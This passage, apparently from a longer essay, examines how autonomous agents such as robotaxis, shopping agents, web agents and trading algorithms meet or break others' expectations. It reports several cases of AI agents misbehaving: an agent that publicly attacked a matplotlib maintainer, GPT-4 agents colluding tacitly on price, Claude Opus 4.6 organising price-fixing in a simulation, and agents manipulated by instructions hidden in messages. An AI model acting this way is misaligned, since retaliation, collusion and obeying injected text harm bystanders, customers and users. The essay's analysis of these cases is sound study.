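By this test, the robotaxis that entered closed lanes made driving errors. Workers who knew that a car was coming could have jumped clear, but lanes are closed so that they don't have to. Passing a school bus while children are getting off is an error for the same reason. Driving into a work zone or a flooded street also endangers the passenger, so an agent that served only its passenger would have had good reason to avoid both. These cases are serious, but they are weak evidence that designers need predictability as a separate aim.

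When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the problem is closer to bystander disempowerment than to surprise. A dispatcher who knew about the car could perhaps send the crew down another street, but the car would still be blocking the first one.

The most revealing cases involve police. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers being confused by his first traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. No sign or road marking told him what to do, but he slowed down and stayed behind them because it was obvious what the officers wanted. A car that passed them might not hit anything, but it would then be on a stretch of road that workers or police believe is empty. An agent that checked only for collisions could miss that problem.

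The hand-signal case is similar. If an officer tells a driver to wait and a truck then hides the officer from view, the driver knows the instruction still stands because she understands what the officer is relying on her to do. In both cases, the robotaxi seems to have lacked an accurate model of what other people expected of it, which is different from a prediction of where they would move.

The cases where surprise was most of the problem are much milder. The lane changes in the tunnel, the car that pulled away behind Schreiber and the robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit would trouble people much less if everyone had known what was coming. None of them led to a recall. This suggests that surprise alone has done less harm than errors, although recalls and news reports are a poor measure of that harm, because a driver who brakes a little harder than she had planned usually doesn't report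 it.

### What the crash figures can and cannot settle

A car that surprises people isn't necessarily more dangerous. According to Bindley, Waymo reported in late 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers. By September 2026, Rivers notes, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but modest errors in the comparison couldn't explain a gap this large.

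Rear-end collisions should be a better indicator of surprise, because a driver who doesn't expect the car in front to stop is likely to run into it. But their share of all crashes can mislead. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them, while robotaxis have 20 crashes over the same distance and are hit from behind in 15. The share is 75% for robotaxis and 30% for human drivers, even though robotaxis are hit from behind half as often.

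The useful comparison is therefore the rate per mile for each type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team from Waymo, compared these rates in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They reported no significant reduction in rear-end injury crashes, but no type of crash was significantly more common than the human benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect if Waymo's cars were much better at avoiding their own mistakes but had less influence over the driver behind. There may also have been too few rear-end crashes to detect a difference.

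Those data end in January 2025, before the change that Bindley described, so they reflect the polite cars more than the assertive ones. Serious-crash figures also leave out most of what bystanders complained about in 2026. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn, so none would count as a crash. Maxwell mentions an unsuccessful bill in Arizona that would have made companies tell regulators about near misses as well. Near-miss reports would have come closer to measuring surprise, because they would include cases where drivers braked in time.

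## What do websites and strangers online expect of an agent acting for someone else?

A driver can watch a robotaxi slow down or edge forward, but a website owner sees only requests for pages. The owner has to guess what a visitor will do next from who it appears to be, how fast it requests pages and whether it follows the site's posted rules. Someone who receives an email has even less information, and usually assumes at first that a person wrote it.

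These clues worked fairly well while programs and people behaved differently. A program might request thousands of pages in a night, while a person looked at a few. An *agentic browser*, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, makes the two harder to tell apart. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as its user. If it also has her passwords and cookies (the data a site uses to recognise a returning visitor), it can act inside her account, and the site may be unable to tell it from her.

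### Posted rules, and the agent that fetches one page

Many sites post rules for automated visitors in a plain text file called *robots.txt*, which sits at a standard address on each site. Martijn Koster, a web developer, proposed it in 1994, when programs that roamed the web were overloading some sites. The owner names a program and lists the parts of the site it should stay out of:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
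Disallow: /accounts/
```

A program that follows the file reads it first, looks for its own name and skips the listed pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the internet standard that formalised the format in 2022 describes the rules as requests, not access control. In Bicchieri's terms, the file states a normative expectation, and an owner may post it while doubting that every program will comply. But an agent can at least read the file before acting, whereas a robotaxi has to infer what an oncoming driver expects.

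Website owners have started to use robots.txt against AI agents. In August 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file to restrict AI bots run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

People disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that fetches a page for one user. Koster designed it for *crawlers*, programs that follow link after link, and not for browsers, in which a person opens a page. Some argue that if a woman asks her agent whether a museum is open on Monday, and the agent checks the museum's page of opening hours, the file doesn't apply. She could have opened the page herself without the museum objecting, so they consider her the visitor. Google applies similar reasoning to some of its own tools, and tells site owners that programs which fetch a page at a user's request generally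 ignore robots.txt.

The museum might reply that nobody looked at its page. An appeal for donations or an advertisement may pay for the site, and the woman saw neither. An agent can also open far more pages than its user would have. If she asks for the cheapest kettle on sale anywhere, it might open 400 pages in a minute, which is closer to crawling than to browsing, even though it is acting for one person. So how much an agent takes from a site, and how fast, seems a better guide to whether the owner has a complaint than whether the agent was acting for a person. This test doesn't address lost advertising, because the owner loses a view even if the agent opens only one page.

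Some agents do follow robots.txt when they fetch pages for a user. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test of ChatGPT-User, which opens web pages when someone using ChatGPT asks about them. The program read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed access. When Cloudflare removed that rule and showed a page refusing entry instead, the program stopped again and didn't come back under another name. Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing bots, calls this the appropriate response. One test of one program can't show how common this behaviour is, and measuring that would be difficult because sites can't count agents they don't recognise.

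### Proving who is visiting

Rules that name particular programs work only if those programs identify themselves. Programs usually do this with a *user-agent string*, a short label sent with each request. The site can't check whether the label is accurate.

A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let sites check whether a program is the agent it claims to be. The company that runs an agent keeps a cryptographic key secret and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the public key to confirm that only the holder of the secret key could have made the signature. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests this way. If an online shop gets a thousand visits from programs calling themselves ChatGPT Agent and only 50 carry a valid signature, it can welcome those 50 and be more cautious with the others.

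A signature lets a website's owner learn from experience, but it doesn't by itself make an agent predictable or legible, because it doesn't show what the agent has come to do. If she has watched one company's signed agents for a month and seen them read two pages and leave, she can reasonably expect the next one to do the same. Without reliable names, she can only form expectations about automated visitors in general, and a few badly behaved programs will lower her opinion of all of them.

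Sites can also offer an *API*, or application programming interface, which is a set of requests that the site agrees to answer for other programs, such as "list the sizes in stock". Desai and Riedl see APIs as part of the answer to agents that exceed their authority or misbehave, since an agent using an API can do only what the site has provided for. However, an agentic browser doesn't need the site's cooperation, because it uses the pages made for people. Sites also don't always want to offer a suitable API. Amazon has one for its affiliates, but Educated Guesswork points out that the API's terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app.

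An agent that identifies itself takes a risk on its user's behalf, because sites can turn it away more easily. Sites have long used the user-agent string to withhold features from certain browsers. Educated Guesswork criticises this practice, which gives the makers of new browsers a reason not to stand out. A robotaxi that makes itself recognisable may lose a few seconds to people who step out in front of it, but an online agent that identifies itself may be unable to complete its task at all.

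### Amazon and Perplexity

That risk is at the centre of a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, an agentic browser whose Assistant can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the core of the dispute is Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would identify the agent. Amazon could have used that label to block it.

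Amazon argues that a site is entitled to know which of its visitors are automated and to refuse them. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, it accuses Perplexity's Comet agent of posing as a human customer using Google's Chrome browser. Amazon says it needs to recognise agents to protect customers' accounts, partly because criminals could hijack the agents. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) also objected that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not offering customers the option of adding a product to a delivery they were already expecting. In a public statement, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

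Perplexity argues that the agent stands in for its user. It told the court that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by people using Comet, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity has also called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

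Comet may be closer to a friend who logs in as you, with your permission, and does your shopping than to Safari or a delivery app. Safari fills in forms but doesn't choose what to buy. A delivery app is a separate business that brings its own customers to a restaurant, whereas Comet uses an account that its user already has with Amazon. Most shops wouldn't notice a friend shopping for one person, and it isn't obvious that they'd have a right to know, but they would notice if the same friend shopped for a million people.

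Educated Guesswork sides with the user and cites principles that web engineers had adopted for browsers. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, tells designers to put users' needs first when a trade-off is necessary. Applied to agents, this principle would almost entirely favour the user over the bystander, at least where the bystander is a website. It makes good sense when a user wants to enlarge the text or hide the advertisements. It is less convincing when the software acts on other people, because a restaurant whose table an agent cancels is not trying to control anyone's screen.

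Amazon's other objections vary in strength. Sellers pay Amazon to place their products high in search results, and an agent can skip those products, so customers may want the experience that Amazon calls degraded. PPC Land adds that Amazon was testing a feature called Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Agents do pose a security risk, because they can mistake text in a web page for an instruction from their user. But Educated Guesswork judges the danger to Amazon's customers no worse than that from serious flaws in ordinary browsers, and doubts that it is enough to explain the lawsuit.

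### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated it was a close call, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to Jones Day, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had collected. The appeals court first suspended the order and then, on 4 August, cancelled it.

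The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a user asks the Assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, and that this person is the user, since the Assistant is a tool. Because the law is mainly a criminal one, he resolved any ambiguity against liability. Amazon's interpretation might also have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

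The court was not persuaded that Amazon would suffer serious harm either. Amazon submitted declarations that the Assistant "may not select the best price", but the affected customers had chosen to use it, and Smith thought it was unclear how much they would blame the Assistant for a bad purchase. Only one of the security risks in the expert evidence involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

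Smith limited the ruling to "access" under these two laws, on the facts before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Smith adds in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate entry through its terms of service with its own customers. The ruling therefore doesn't give agents a general right to go wherever their users can.

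Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter (summarised in MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and that is the latest ruling.

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without being able to see them. People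 who sent Muse to shop saw a message that began "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

The message is addressed to the customer because she agreed to those conditions. If the user is the visitor, as Perplexity argued and the court accepted, then she is also the one who breaks the site's rules when her agent does. She could lose her account if the agent ignored those rules to save her five minutes. So even an agent that cared only about its user would have some reason to check a site's terms and to ask her before breaking them.

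This dispute is mainly about permission, and surprise plays a smaller part. By the time Amazon sued, it knew that Comet's agent would come and roughly what it would do, but it couldn't tell which visits were the agent's. It would still have objected if it could, because it wanted to refuse them. The clearest harm from not knowing was the time that Amazon's employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet. Chesney found essentially undisputed evidence that this and similar work had cost well over $5,000, the minimum loss for a claim under the federal law. That is trivial for Amazon, but a small shop that had to do the same for twenty agents might find it a serious burden.

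### Is there a person at the other end?

People who receive a message usually expect that a human wrote it, and they rely on this in small ways. A landlord who gets a thoughtful enquiry about a flat assumes that someone spent ten minutes on it and is seriously interested, so she spends ten minutes on a reply. If an agent has sent the same enquiry to 80 landlords, most of their replies will be wasted, even though the agent told none of them anything false.

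Riedl and Desai draw on the law on people who act for others to describe what they call the *disclosure problem*. Someone dealing with an agent needs to know that there is a principal behind it, so that she can decide whether to do business with that principal and know whom to hold responsible if things go wrong. For example, a violin maker who refuses to sell to dealers would want to know that the buyer emailing her is acting for one.

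Current training doesn't reliably cover such a case. AI companies largely aim to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai describe the usual standard of honesty as giving accurate information without misleading the user, which leaves out the violin maker. They want the definitions of honesty and harmlessness to include both loyalty to the user and disclosure to third parties. These could conflict, since the dealer might get a better price, or get the violin at all, only if the agent keeps quiet about him.

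European law now requires a different kind of disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some law enforcement systems. California's earlier bot law, in force from 2019, was much narrower. It prohibited trying to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote by hiding that an account was automated.

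Article 50 fits a customer service chatbot easily. It probably also covers an agent whose job is to write to strangers, since it interacts with the people it writes to. An agent that mostly clicks through websites and once fills in a contact form is harder to classify, because its provider may not have meant it to interact with anyone except its user. The duty to inform doesn't help a website's owner when an agent only presses buttons on her pages, because no person is there to be informed.

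"Disclosure" can therefore refer to several separate facts, and a stranger who learns one of them may still lack the one she needs.

| What the stranger learns | How she can learn it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| That she is dealing with software | A notice of the kind Article 50 requires | Who runs it and whom it acts for |
| Which company runs the agent | A signature such as Web Bot Auth | Which user sent it, and why |
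| Whom the agent acts for | The agent names its principal | Whether a person or a program is writing |

It would help the landlord most to know how many other landlords received the same message, but the table doesn't include this. Telling her that software wrote it might lead her to guess that many did, but she may then also ignore a person who used an agent to write a single careful enquiry.

### Local custom in shared spaces

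Forums, wikis and open-source projects are run by their contributors, who are often unpaid, and each has its own customs. These customs have no equivalent of robots.txt. Newcomers learn them from contributor guides, old discussions and being corrected, and some make little sense to anyone who looks only at the task.

In February 2026, an AI agent broke a custom of this kind at matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, by proposing a change meant to make some code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. By his own account, the project required a human contributor who understood each change, and the maintainers had reserved simple tasks like this one for newcomers who wanted to learn. An agent that measured success by faster code would have no reason to leave such a task alone, because the maintainers cared more about teaching newcomers than about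 the speed gain.

The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It had looked into his past contributions, and in the post it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and speculated about his motives. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh couldn't tell who was running the agent, so he had nobody to complain to. He thought the attack hadn't worked on him but that one like it could work on someone else.

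By the test used for the robotaxis, the problem with the original proposal was mostly that it broke an expectation. If the maintainers had known it was coming from an agent, they could have turned it down in advance with almost no effort. The attack would have been wrong even if Shambaugh had fully expected it. Surprise may have made it more unpleasant, since maintainers turn down proposals all the time and don't expect the contributor to research their history in response, though angry people have sometimes done that too.

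The AI Village project produced a milder case. Its organisers give a group of AI models their own computers and email accounts, set them goals and let the public watch. In late 2025 the goal was to perform acts of kindness, and on Christmas Day one of the models emailed Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, to thank him for his work. Pike responded with a furious public post. The email didn't pretend to come from a person, so a duty like the one in Article 50 would have changed nothing. People value a thank-you letter largely because somebody felt grateful and took the trouble to write it, which isn't true of a message that a program produced to meet a goal.

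The email took up perhaps a minute of Pike's time. Earlier that autumn, models in the same project had sent hundreds of emails to charities and journalists to promote things they had made, and the organisers' own review found factual errors in most of those emails. They were less startling than the one Pike received but potentially more harmful, because a charity might have believed one and acted on it. After the complaints at Christmas, the organisers told the models to stop sending unsolicited email. This rule will also prevent some welcome messages, but a model can follow it without guessing how a stranger will feel.

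## When does being predictable help or hurt the user of a trading agent?

A robotaxi's passenger loses a few seconds when pedestrians know that the car will stop for them. A trading agent's user can lose far more when other traders anticipate its trades. Suppose a pension fund tells its agent to sell a million shares by Friday. If other traders find out on Monday, they can sell first and buy back more cheaply once the fund has pushed the price down. The fund does nothing wrong by keeping its plans private, and the other traders have no obvious right to know them.

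Markets are therefore the hardest case for the idea that agents should be predictable to bystanders, who here include everyone the fund might trade with. But secrecy isn't always best for the user, since sellers sometimes get a better price by announcing their sales in advance. Economists have a well-known model of each situation.

### Selling when others know you have to

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model a market with a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors who will hold more of an asset only if its price falls. When one large trader runs into trouble and has to sell everything, the other large traders know this and sell too.

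In the numerical example, two funds each own 8 shares, and the price is 116. Each share the funds sell lowers the price by 1, and each share they buy raises it by 1. The first fund has to sell all 8 of its shares, while the second wants to end up with 10. The table compares what happens if the second fund waits for the first to finish selling with what happens if it sells its own 8 shares at the same time.

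| | Second fund waits | Second fund sells too |
|---|---|---|
| Price during the sale | Falls from 116 to 108 | Falls from 116 to 100 |
| What the first fund receives | 896 (8 shares at an average of 112) | 864 (8 shares at an average of 108) |
| What the second fund then buys | 2 shares at an average of 109 | 10 shares at an average of 105 |
| Final price | 110 | 110 |

When the second fund joins in, the first fund gets 32 less and the second gains that same amount, because it pays a net 186 for its two extra shares instead of 218. The long-term investors break even as a group, because they buy and sell at the same prices. The second fund knows the price will settle at 110, but it keeps selling below that because the first fund's remaining sales will push the price lower still.

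Predators do less damage when there are more of them, because each one wants to buy back before the others do. By Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formulas, when a third of the large traders have to sell, the price falls 3.3 points below its final level if there are two predators, but only 0.3 points if there are eighteen. If the other traders have enough spare capacity, they start buying immediately and nobody preys on the seller. So secrecy is most valuable to a user who has to sell a lot quickly in a market with few other large traders.

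A trader can also become predictable by following a fixed rule. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price drops to a set level, and institutions that have to sell a bond when its credit rating falls. An AI agent that many people use could have the same weakness. If it always sells a share that has dropped 10%, anyone can learn this by testing their own copy, then wait for the drop or even try to cause it.

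### Announcing an order in advance

The opposite strategy is *sunshine trading*, in which a trader announces the size of an order before placing it. According to Admati and Pfleiderer's *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991), an announcement can show that the trader has no private information about the asset, and it gives people who might take the other side of the trade time to enter the market.

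Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares that are worth $50 each. If the order arrives unexplained, buyers think there is a 20% chance that the seller knows about a problem that makes the shares worth only $45, so the shares are worth $49 to them on average. Few buyers happen to be watching, and each would have to take a large, risky holding, so they want another 50 cents off, and the fund gets $48.50 a share.

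Now suppose the fund announces the sale a day earlier, and everyone believes it is selling only to raise cash for pensions. Buyers no longer worry about hidden bad news. More of them turn up, each takes fewer shares, and they accept a discount of 10 cents. The fund gets $49.90 a share, or $14,000 more in total.

Admati and Pfleiderer find that announcing a trade usually reduces the announcer's costs but can help or hurt other traders. In the example, another trader who needs cash but hasn't announced her sale may now look more suspicious. If buyers come to think that 40% of unexplained sellers know something bad, they will value her shares at $48 instead of $49. But she may gain if she sells while the extra buyers are around.

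The announcement works only if people believe it, since a seller who knew about a problem would have reason to pose as a pension fund short of cash. In a presentation, Venkataraman (2012) summarises the theory as favouring an announcement when the order is large and the trader can credibly show that it isn't acting on private information. This is easy for a fund that has to follow published rules, but would be much harder for a hedge fund's agent.

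In both models, the other traders know that the seller isn't acting on bad news. The models differ mainly in who responds, which is why they seem to support opposite advice. A few large rivals may exploit the seller, whereas many competing buyers will bid the price up.

Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues tested this in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, using the largest exchange-traded fund that tracks the price of crude oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at a later date. The fund regularly has to sell contracts that are about to expire and buy later ones, and everyone can predict these trades. On those days, more traders than usual offered to take the other side, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic predation. Venkataraman, one of the researchers, reports that prices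 recovered from a trade within 15 minutes. In the researchers' model, even a single strategic trader helps a predictable seller if prices recover fast enough.

The fund's trades still cost it about 3% a year. The researchers attribute this to the large volume of trading, and nobody knows what the same trades would have cost if made in secret. So the study is good evidence that predictable funds don't always attract predatory traders, but it doesn't show that predictability saved this fund money.

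### The algorithm that ignored price and time

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started an algorithm to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company wanted to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell further. Within 15 minutes, the market had collapsed and begun to recover, an event now called the *flash crash*.

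MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the investigation report by staff of the two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. The company had set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale this large, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time, the algorithm sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

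A volume target makes the algorithm sell faster only when the market is busier. This is less cautious than it sounds, because high volume doesn't necessarily mean that anyone wants to keep what they buy. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If the buyers then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, although there is no new demand. Something like this happened on the day, when high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly, traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

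The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. But many firms' automated systems had stopped trading individual shares, so there were almost no buyers for some people's sell orders. A few shares traded for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. Many of the worst trades came from ordinary investors, including some whose stop-loss orders had sold automatically. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those at prices at least 60% away from the prices at 2:40, so a sale at half the 2:40 price still stood.

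The algorithm followed its user's instructions exactly. Anyone who knew its rule could have predicted its sales quite well, but other traders didn't know the rule or how much was left to sell. Some firms told the investigators they had feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Buyers in the sunshine example have the same worry about an unexplained order, but it was much stronger on 6 May.

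People still disagree about how much of the crash the algorithm caused. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade and so had a reputation to protect, pointed out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. But these percentages understate its role, because the totals include all the contracts that fast traders were passing to each other. A better comparison is with sellers who were reducing their holdings for longer than a few minutes. According to the official report, these sellers sold slightly more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and the algorithm sold about 35,000 of them, or roughly two-fifths.

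CME Group's other objection is stronger. More than half of the order went through under the same rule while prices were recovering, so the algorithm can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself.

A later study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. But these firms and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. Menkveld's *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017) blames a breakdown in arbitrage, which is buying in one market and immediately selling in another. Without arbitrage, a large seller can sell only to the buyers in its own market. His paper with Bart Yueshen, also called *The Flash Crash*, adds that such a breakdown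 can be extremely costly for the seller. If that is right, ignoring the price hurt the user as well as everyone else.

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's algorithm never placed orders designed to trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own data, found that about half of its orders were designed to do so.

Announcing the sale could have helped or hurt. In Cespa and Vives's model (*Market opacity and fragility*, 2025), a lack of transparency can turn a small shortage of buyers into a steep sell-off, and making orders more visible raises total welfare. An announcement would also have reassured other traders that the sale was only a hedge. But the market was short of buyers that afternoon, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model suggests that some traders would have sold ahead of it. The safest improvement was probably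 to sell more slowly and stop when the price fell sharply, which the algorithm could have done without telling anyone its plans.

### Keeping quiet and sending false signals

A trader who hides its plans leaves others uncertain, while one who *spoofs* gives them false beliefs by placing orders that it intends to cancel before anyone can accept them.

Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 contracts that currently cost $100 each. He offers to buy them at $99.75, and then places orders to sell 500 at $100.25. Other traders see the sell orders, conclude that the price is about to fall, and sell him his 10 contracts at $99.75. He then cancels the sell orders. In robotics terms, he has made a false goal legible to the other traders.

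Traders take an order as a sign that someone is willing to trade, because most orders come from people who are. If enough orders turn out to be decoys, traders will stop relying on them and demand a better price for the risk of being fooled, which also makes trading more expensive for people who never spoofed anyone. The harm is the same even if, as a spoofer might argue, anyone could have accepted his orders while they lasted and people who read more into them did so at their own risk. The pension fund that keeps its plans secret doesn't cause this harm, because nobody relied on a signal it sent.

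The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in US futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The intent matters because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under this provision, partly because the programmer who wrote his software testified that it was designed to keep its large orders from being filled. Evidence like this may not exist for an agent that learns its own strategy. In a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, a learning algorithm optimized only for profit discovered market manipulation by itself. European market abuse rules may cover such agents more easily, because they also apply to orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals, whatever the trader intended.

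In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the E-mini market and contributing to the flash crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They examined all the orders in the data at millisecond intervals. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but at prices far from the current one, and they found little or no relationship between such orders and later price changes. They consider the official explanation consistent with the data, though they also found delays in trade reporting that might have scared buyers away. Sarao's false signals would have been wrong even if they had almost no effect on the crash, because he was trying to make other traders act on them.

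### What the rules require of trading algorithms

Rules on algorithmic trading are mostly meant to prevent accidents and deception. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has since 2018 required firms that trade with algorithms to test and monitor them, and to have controls that prevent mistaken orders and disorderly markets. More detailed rules require limits on the price and size of orders, and a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. In the US, a 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to check orders against set limits before sending them.

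The limits wouldn't necessarily have stopped the algorithm of 6 May, which sent many small orders at ordinary prices. Exchanges therefore also need ways to stop trading when prices move too fast. After the crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any of the largest shares whose price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. Traders can learn in advance what will trigger a pause, even though they don't know what other traders will do.

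None of these rules requires a firm to tell its competitors what it is about to buy. Under MiFID II, a regulator can demand a description of a firm's strategies and the limits on its algorithms. So if a pension fund's agent behaves dangerously, the regulator, which has no interest in trading against the fund, can find out why.

*Market makers* do have to be fairly predictable. They earn money by continually offering both to buy and to sell, and other people rely on those offers. MiFID II requires firms that use algorithms for this purpose to keep making offers for a specified part of the trading day. The requirement is lifted in exceptional circumstances, which is understandable because no firm wants to be the only buyer in a crash, but this weakens the duty when other traders need it most.

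### When pricing agents anticipate one another

So far, predictability has mainly put the user at risk, but when agents set prices in a shop, it can help their users at the customers' expense.

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $6. Each charges $10, sells 50 a week and makes $200. If one cuts its price to $9, it gets all 100 customers and makes $300 a week until the other shop matches the cut, after which each sells 50 and makes only $150. The cut is well worth it if the rival takes a month to react, but if the rival's pricing agent matches every cut within a minute, the shop gains almost nothing and then loses $50 a week. Each shop can predict this, so neither cuts its price, even though they have no agreement, and every customer pays an extra dollar.

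Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models would do this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In a simulated market, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices, sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but couldn't communicate with each other. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about colluding.

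The agents reached prices well above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions made a large difference. Prices were higher when the agents were told not to undermine profitability than when they were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. An ordinary shop owner might write either instruction without any thought of collusion. In their written plans, agents given the first instruction expressed more concern about starting a price war, which may explain the high prices.

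Newer models can collude more openly. In early 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated market with other vending-machine operators and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It wrote to its rivals and organised price-fixing. This is easier to prohibit than what GPT-4 did, because the messages are evidence of an agreement. US competition law generally prohibits collusion only if there is some kind of agreement, so two agents that merely learn to expect each other's reactions may not be breaking the law.

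Financial trading agents may be able to do the same. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated well-informed traders that learned by trial and error. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, again without communicating. In some conditions, they did so by punishing any trader that became too aggressive. In others, they had all wrongly learned that aggressive trading is unprofitable. The second mechanism doesn't require anticipation, so high profits alone don't prove that agents are predicting one another.

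These simulations have few competitors and simple markets, while real shops also have to worry about new rivals. But Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in a real market, studying German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The finding is less certain because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices changed, but it is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

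Designing pricing agents to do what other sellers expect would therefore make the problem worse. Each shop correctly expects the other to match its price cuts, and both rely on that expectation, but their customers would be better off if it were wrong.

### Agents that shop and sell for people

Most people may well use an agent for everyday tasks, such as finding a plumber or selling a camera. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft Research simulated a market in which 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents to order meals and hire builders. The customers' agents could get close to the best possible results only when the search system showed them the right businesses.

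The models also tended strongly to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A business that knew this would spend its money on faster replies instead of better food. The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the agents, for instance with fake credentials or instructions hidden in messages. Some models resisted nearly all of this, while others sent every payment to the manipulative business. These models were from 2025, and current ones may be harder to exploit. But everyone who uses the same agent is exposed to the same weaknesses, so a business that discovers one can use it against all of them.

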